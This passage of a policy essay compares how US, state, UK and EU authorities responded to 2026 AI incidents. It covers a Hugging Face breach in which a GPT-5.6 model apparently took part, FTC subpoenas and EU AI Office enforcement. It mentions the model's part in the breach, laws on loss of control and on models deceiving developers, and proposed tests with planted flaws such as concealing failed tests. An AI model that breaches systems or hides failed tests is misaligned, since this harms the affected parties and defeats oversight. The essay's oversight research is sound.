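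### How Washington, the states and London responded

Two days after OpenAI identified itself, members of the US House of Representatives unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for technology, came out in favour of a "kill switch" in October, but Congress has not enacted one.

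Among American authorities, the FTC has done the most. On 30 September the Washington Post reported that it had opened a broad investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can do this because it has authority over unfair and deceptive practices that affect consumers (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety*). The news came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). By mid-October the FTC had issued subpoenas, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

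The FTC therefore demanded documents without any AI statute, at about the same time as the AI Office sent its questions about the incidents. But consumer law is an awkward basis for the case. If a company promised customers that it tested its models safely and did not, the FTC could call the promise deceptive. It would have a harder time with a company that promised nothing. It can also usually seek fines only when a company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule.

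*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The National Security Agency already decides which models the June order covers, so intelligence agencies now hold much of the federal role that CAISI might have had. These agencies know a lot about hacking, but they publish much less than a standards institute.

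California's SB 53 was the only one of the three states' frontier laws in force that summer, and it may not have covered the breach. It requires developers to report when their loss of control over a model causes death or injury, or when a model deceives them in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. No one is reported to have been hurt at Hugging Face. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI sent one.

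The British government answered the incidents with Burnham's proposals for international standards, not with a duty to report them to AISI.

### What early access did not prevent

The incidents are also a test of early access. DW reported that OpenAI had delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Weeks later, a GPT-5.6 model took part in the Hugging Face breach, which the government's caution before the launch had not prevented.

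Early testing can still be useful, but the case suggests that a government needs to know how a company works internally as well as what its products can do. The failure lay partly in how OpenAI ran its own tests, and an outside team that examines a finished model may never see the developer's test environment. An unreleased model also played the larger part in the failure. A government can learn what a product can do through access to the model, but learning how the company works usually takes inspections, internal documents or staff who are willing to talk.

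Access that depends on consent is also fragile. In September, the White House interrupted AISI's supply of new models. Voluntary testing works less well on the companies that most need it, because those that want to hide a problem are the most likely to refuse.

In its stronger form, the British argument is that legal powers are useless to officials who don't know what to ask for. That is true, but the AI Office's August questions about outside evaluators and stolen models suggest that its staff do know. The Office has not yet shown that it can test a model as well as AISI can. The claim that expertise matters more than law is reasonably convincing for finding dangerous capabilities before a release, but weak for incidents, where the EU got furthest by using legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack.

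### Too slow and too small

Critics think the AI Office has been too gentle. In November, campaign organisations, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also say that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example by checking how much computing power a developer used or whether it reported its test results correctly.

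The timetable partly supports the critics. If formal proceedings open in January 2027, almost six months will have passed since OpenAI identified itself, and the case may then last years. But the office had no power to compel anyone until twelve days after that announcement, and it used its new powers within a month of getting them. An authority that fined a company before reading its answers would probably lose in court.

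Virkkunen replies to such criticism that the office "has started enforcing these rules" and that the Commission stands ready to take all necessary steps. The Commission points to the 140 people in the AI Office as a whole. It planned to hire 53 more, partly with money from another EU programme, according to an MLex report that Bertuzzi (2025) shared. Even 36 evaluators could do serious work on the handful of companies that train the most capable models, but they would struggle to run several long evaluations at once while also reading incident reports and answering a company's lawyers.

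### The missing national authorities

National authorities, not the AI Office, would normally check the Lyon company's CV-ranking tool, because they enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. Each member state had to appoint its authorities and name a single contact point by 2 August 2025. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites. The figure probably overstates the problem, since some of the others may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission, but it does not suggest that most governments treated the task as urgent.

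The Commission responded by giving governments more time through the Omnibus and by planning to centralise enforcement in Brussels, which included creating the 53 new posts. Central enforcement makes sense for chatbots and large models, which a few companies sell across the whole EU. It does little for a job applicant in a small member state who thinks a local employer's software is biased, because the AI Office is unlikely to inspect personnel departments.

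European data protection authorities could have audited such tools under the GDPR during the delay, as their British counterpart did in 2024, so applicants still had some protection.

### A fair test of the three

Researchers could compare the three systems fairly by having the AI Office, AISI and CAISI examine the same AI models. Counting staff, powers or information requests cannot show which system checks companies best. With a developer's help, the researchers could build several versions of a model and hide a different flaw in each, such as a tendency to conceal failed tests. All three bodies would get the same access for the same number of weeks, and the researchers would count the flaws each body found and the false alarms it raised.

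To measure an authority's power rather than its expertise, researchers would have to study real disputes, especially those in which a company at first refused a request. They would record how long the authority took to get the information or the model, whether it could independently confirm the company's claims, and whether the company changed anything as a result. AISI might do very well with willing companies and fail completely with one that refused. An average across all companies would hide this difference, so researchers should report the results for the two groups separately.

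Incidents that the authorities never hear about are the hardest to count, but a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake could work for them. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose developers report ten incidents to an authority in a year, outside researchers independently find six, and three appear on both lists. The developers reported half of the incidents that the researchers found, so their ten reports are probably about half of the true total, which would be about 20. This estimate would be too low if companies reported incidents only because researchers were about to publish them. Authorities would therefore have to record the date on which they received each report. The Commission declined to give that date in the case of the German wiki.
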